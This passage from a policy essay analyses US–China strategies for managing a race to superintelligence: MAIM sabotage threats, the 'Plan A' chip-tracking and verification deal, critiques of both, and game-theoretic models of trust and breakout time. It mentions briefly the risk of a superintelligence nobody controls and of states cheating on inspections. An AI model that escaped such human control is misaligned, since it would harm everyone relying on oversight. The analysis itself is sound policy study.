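Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as predicted. The first step is uncertain partly because many influential people in China doubt that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. The second could fail because China might fear a nuclear war more than American dominance, or expect to catch up by copying. The United States could also advance in many small increments, none of which seemed to justify an attack. The third depends on whether American leaders would see backing down as weakness. China could make backing down easier by limiting its own AI too.

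Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason to attack than China has, because Russia has little hope of competing in AI. A follower that expects second place to be ruinous will accept poor odds to avoid it, as the weak duellist does.

Critics at RAND doubt that threats of sabotage are credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls an earlier essay in which he and two colleagues argued that neither country could reach the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. The essay described "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each country would search for signs of danger in constant fear of missing the decisive moment.

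Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopt their proposals. A government that fears domination will consider attacking even without MAIM. But their reply addresses only the claim that MAIM creates the danger. A declared threat also pressures leaders to act on uncertain evidence, because they lose credibility if they don't.

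The two sides also disagree about whether the threat needs a clear threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja name the recursion as a clear threshold, but argue that vaguer threats can work too. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without stating how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat by shutting down the American power grid. However, everyone would notice a blackout within minutes, while experts could argue for months about whether a laboratory had started a recursion.

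The threat may also fail to deter because a state that defies it may end up little worse off than one that obeys. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues pointed out that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or carries on and is attacked. Iklé saw that if the response to a violation only restores the earlier balance, a state has little reason not to try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and would reveal its intentions, which would justify stronger measures. This answer relies less on the loss of the AI project to deter a defiant state and more on the risk of a wider conflict.

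An attack might not delay a rival for long either. Suppose a country's computing power is growing fivefold a year and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country replaces everything it lost in about five months. The attacker would then have to choose between attacking again and accepting a rival with a grievance, a choice Israel and the United States faced with Iran.

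### Protecting AI projects or leaving them exposed

Mazarr would rather make such attacks pointless. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States keep up with the best AI so that it never feels desperate. He also proposes that it disperse and protect its data centres and prepare the whole country to withstand accidents and attacks involving AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and to be better at some tasks than others, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If he is wrong and one country could suddenly dominate, promises made beforehand would reassure nobody.

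Mazarr criticises MAIM for reversing the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on each side protecting enough weapons to retaliate after a first strike. But each side also left its cities largely undefended, which gave the other confidence that it could deter an attack. Mazarr would protect AI data centres like the missiles, rather than leave them exposed like the cities, as MAIM proposes.

The right comparison depends on whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. Pimpale disagrees with Winter-Levy and Lalwani about this. If it could, a well-protected AI project would frighten rivals as much as working missile defences would. If it could not, protecting the project would endanger no one else and would remove a temptation to attack it.

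### Who could start again first after a halt?

Instead of threatening each other, the two countries could agree to stop or slow down. They would then be much like the disarmed nuclear powers Schelling considered in 1962 and again in 2009. Peace would depend on whether a race to rearm favoured whoever started first. If a country that started late could still protect itself, neither would need to hurry.

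After a halt in AI, each country would have its own breakout time. Chips hidden before the halt, stored copies of the most capable models, and researchers who knew how to build the next one would all shorten it. The agreement protects a country if it can detect a violation and respond in less than its rival's breakout time.

Two armies can't both be safe by this test if each responds by mobilising, because only the faster one can catch up. An agreement on AI could avoid that problem by giving each country a way to respond other than racing. If each can quickly stop the other's violation, its safety doesn't depend on how fast it could build the forbidden AI itself, so both can be safe.

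### Plan A

The most detailed design for such an agreement is "Plan A" in *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China stop AI from rapidly improving itself, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, explains how the two countries would check on each other without relying on trust. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors from both countries could track every new chip. They could find most existing chips because the largest data centres are the size of small cities, and trace most of the rest through sales records. Nearly all chips would then move to licensed data centres, where each country could monitor what the other was doing. The monitoring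 equipment would take another one or two years to develop.

The group expects to find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips in this way, and calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. A rough check gives this limited support. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes AI research about five times as fast. At that rate, a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would need about 19 years to do work that would take a year with all of them. But if quadrupling computing power only doubles research speed, a rule of thumb from Parrack's figures, the project would need about eight years and could finish before 2040.

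The hidden share might also be larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (an H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of computing power). The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Court cases and press investigations account for fewer than half of these. Sales records won't lead inspectors to smuggled chips, but inspectors might still find them because many may sit in large data centres.

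The AI Futures Project did consider deliberate cheating. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI chips without leaving unambiguous evidence. According to the same post, secret projects would be much more dangerous if the deal came after AI had begun to automate its own development, because a cheat would then start with better models and need fewer chips. The group gives a secret project less than a 10 per cent chance of success in its scenario, though one reader objected that China might be satisfied with just slowing the United States down.

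Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is more doubtful about the checks. He notes that the project's own assessment lists work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track, yet the scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

Plan A also has a deadline, because agreements lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it in 2023. Chips and methods also keep improving, so a small hidden laboratory could one day train dangerous AI. Plan A would therefore use the years gained to let AI reach the level of the best human experts, then pause there while very large numbers of these systems worked on making superintelligence safe.

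A draft treaty published in 2025 would restrict progress more tightly. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the amount of computation used to train a model and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using today's AI. Like Plan A, the treaty would rely on tracking chips and checking how their owners use them.

### Why the danger could grow during the halt

Under the Plan A deal, the world keeps building chips but limits how they may be used. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. The world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, AI could improve itself much faster than it would have without one.

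Suppose AI's rapid self-improvement would have taken a year without a deal. The table compares how long it would take after a deal collapses, first using the estimate Davidson takes from the AI Futures Project and then using the slower rule of thumb from Parrack's figures.

| When the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | If ten times the chips gives five times the speed | If four times the chips gives twice the speed |
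|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks | About five weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours | Less than four days |

If inspectors took a week to notice a violation and leaders took another week to agree on a response, they would be only just in time in 2033 on the faster estimate, and far too late in 2040 on either estimate. Plan A also adds to the danger by requiring companies to publish their research, including techniques that governments ban, so a cheater could adopt several years' worth of banned improvements at once.

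The plan relies on a threat much like MAIM. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission messages from the other to keep working. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the aim is to return everyone to the situation before the deal. Destroying an almost empty building in a third country would also be less likely to start a war than attacking the rival's own territory.

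Davidson doubts that the injured country would carry out its threat to destroy the cheat's data centres, because it would lose its own in return. To keep the cheat from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy the other side's chip factories and robots and lose its own, and by then these might make up most of both economies. Under the plan, the United States would have about 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20 per cent. Each would also keep older chips in storage, out of the other's reach, and the United States would have 80 per cent of these and China 8. If China punished an American violation, both countries would be left with only their stored chips, and the American advantage would grow from less than two to one to ten to one.

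A government unwilling to do that might decide to race instead, and a few days of hesitation would have the same effect. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the threat automatically. But a false alarm could then wreck two economies before anyone checked it, the same kind of danger Schelling saw in missiles that had to launch within minutes.

He leans towards a different deal, in which the world stops building AI chips and lets AI improve slowly through better methods. Anyone who cheated would then have far less unused computing power to exploit. It would also be easier to start building chips later than to persuade countries to destroy the ones they had. But better methods can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can, and AI improved this way may be harder to understand and control. The 2025 draft treaty limits training, so it would face the same problem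 as Plan A unless it also kept the number of chips from growing.

### What if the two countries disagree?

Countries can also have disputes when neither is cheating. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators think it is dangerous and Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until both countries ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that governments would not give a rival that much power over their economies without first agreeing how to settle such disputes.

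The critique adds that radar can show both nuclear powers that missiles are in the air, while a dangerous AI project gives no such signal. One country might also use its power over the other's data centres for an unrelated purpose, perhaps because its own economy depended less on data centres. Kokotajlo replied that even a loosely organised deal would be better than the present race, and invited others to propose better rules.

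They also disagreed about whether China would want a deal. Plan A assumes that it would, because an agreed tie is better than losing. The critique points out that China leads in batteries, robots and many other industries and may not see an AI gap of about eight months as a threat to its survival. Kokotajlo answered that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become more interested if China caught up. The same gap may therefore make the trailing country more willing to negotiate and the leading country less willing.

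### A problem of trust?

Plan A assumes that each side will cheat if it can get away with it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that well-informed governments would not want to, because they face a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The argument starts from the beliefs that make people want to race. If superintelligence could defeat any army, a race for it might provoke a war, end with a system nobody controlled, or let whoever ran the winning project seize power at home.

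In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. Their printed table swaps the last two figures, but only this order fits their argument. With these payoffs, a side does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than one in nine. Even quite unreliable inspections could therefore give each side enough confidence to hold back.

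That threshold depends on the numbers. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be at least 50 per cent sure that the other would wait, and if it were worth more than 10, the two sides would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Being left behind might also be far worse than 0. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival, and such a state would regard falling under a rival's power as one of the worst possible outcomes. If being left behind were worth −20 and racing alone were still worth 2, the threshold would be about 72 per cent.

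In their own example, the fear is strong enough to cause a race. The United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. A government concerned only with national survival would build one. That government would hold back if inspections could cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent, which requires good inspections but not perfect ones.

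Inspections that show whether a rival is complying may also reveal how to attack it. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that this is the main reason arms agreements are rare. Schelling's example of the grounded B-36 bombers shows the same problem. Katzke and Futerman expect it to be milder here, because a superintelligence project would look different from most civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. In 2026 that was less clear, because the companies closest to automating AI research also sold AI to very large numbers of customers.

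### Where the two governments stood in late 2026

The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in the autumn of 2026, but by early December their governments had published no agreement that limited AI development or let either country inspect the other's data centres. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at between 5 and 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thought the chance of catastrophe would be about 15 per cent even with the plan. He told Axios, in its *First look* report on the plan's release, that it was still good to recommend the right thing to people who would probably not listen.

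He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this would slow China down too, because China is drafting behind the United States, but President Trump had already rejected a slowdown.

### Would equal breakout times make an agreement steadier?

Suppose each country needs three months to notice that the other has broken an agreement and one month to stop it. If both have a breakout time of six months, the agreement protects both. If one has a breakout time of two months and the other eighteen, the slower country has no protection, even though the average breakout time is longer. If both have a breakout time of two months, neither is protected. Whether an agreement protects both countries depends on the shorter breakout time, so making the times equal helps only if it lengthens that one.

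Inequality also affects the threats that keep both sides complying with an agreement. The stored chips in Plan A would leave the United States far ahead if the deal collapsed, so it would fear a collapse less, and China would have more reason to overlook an American violation. More equal stores would make China's threat to end the deal more believable. But American leaders might then refuse to sign, because the stores assure them that they could regain their earlier lead.

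Moving towards equality is risky too. Under Plan A, China would nearly match American computing power, and it would catch up in methods because companies would have to publish them. Davidson warns that this would give China a much better chance of winning if the race restarted. An American government that foresaw this would have a reason to leave the deal early, just as a declining state has a reason to fight before the balance shifts. A gradual change would ease the problem, as it does in Powell's model.

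Long breakout times on both sides would reduce all of these dangers. If breaking out took a year, a country that suspected its rival of cheating could check the evidence, consult its allies and try mild responses before destructive ones, even if its own breakout time was different. Equal breakout times of only a few days would give each country the same reason to cheat first.
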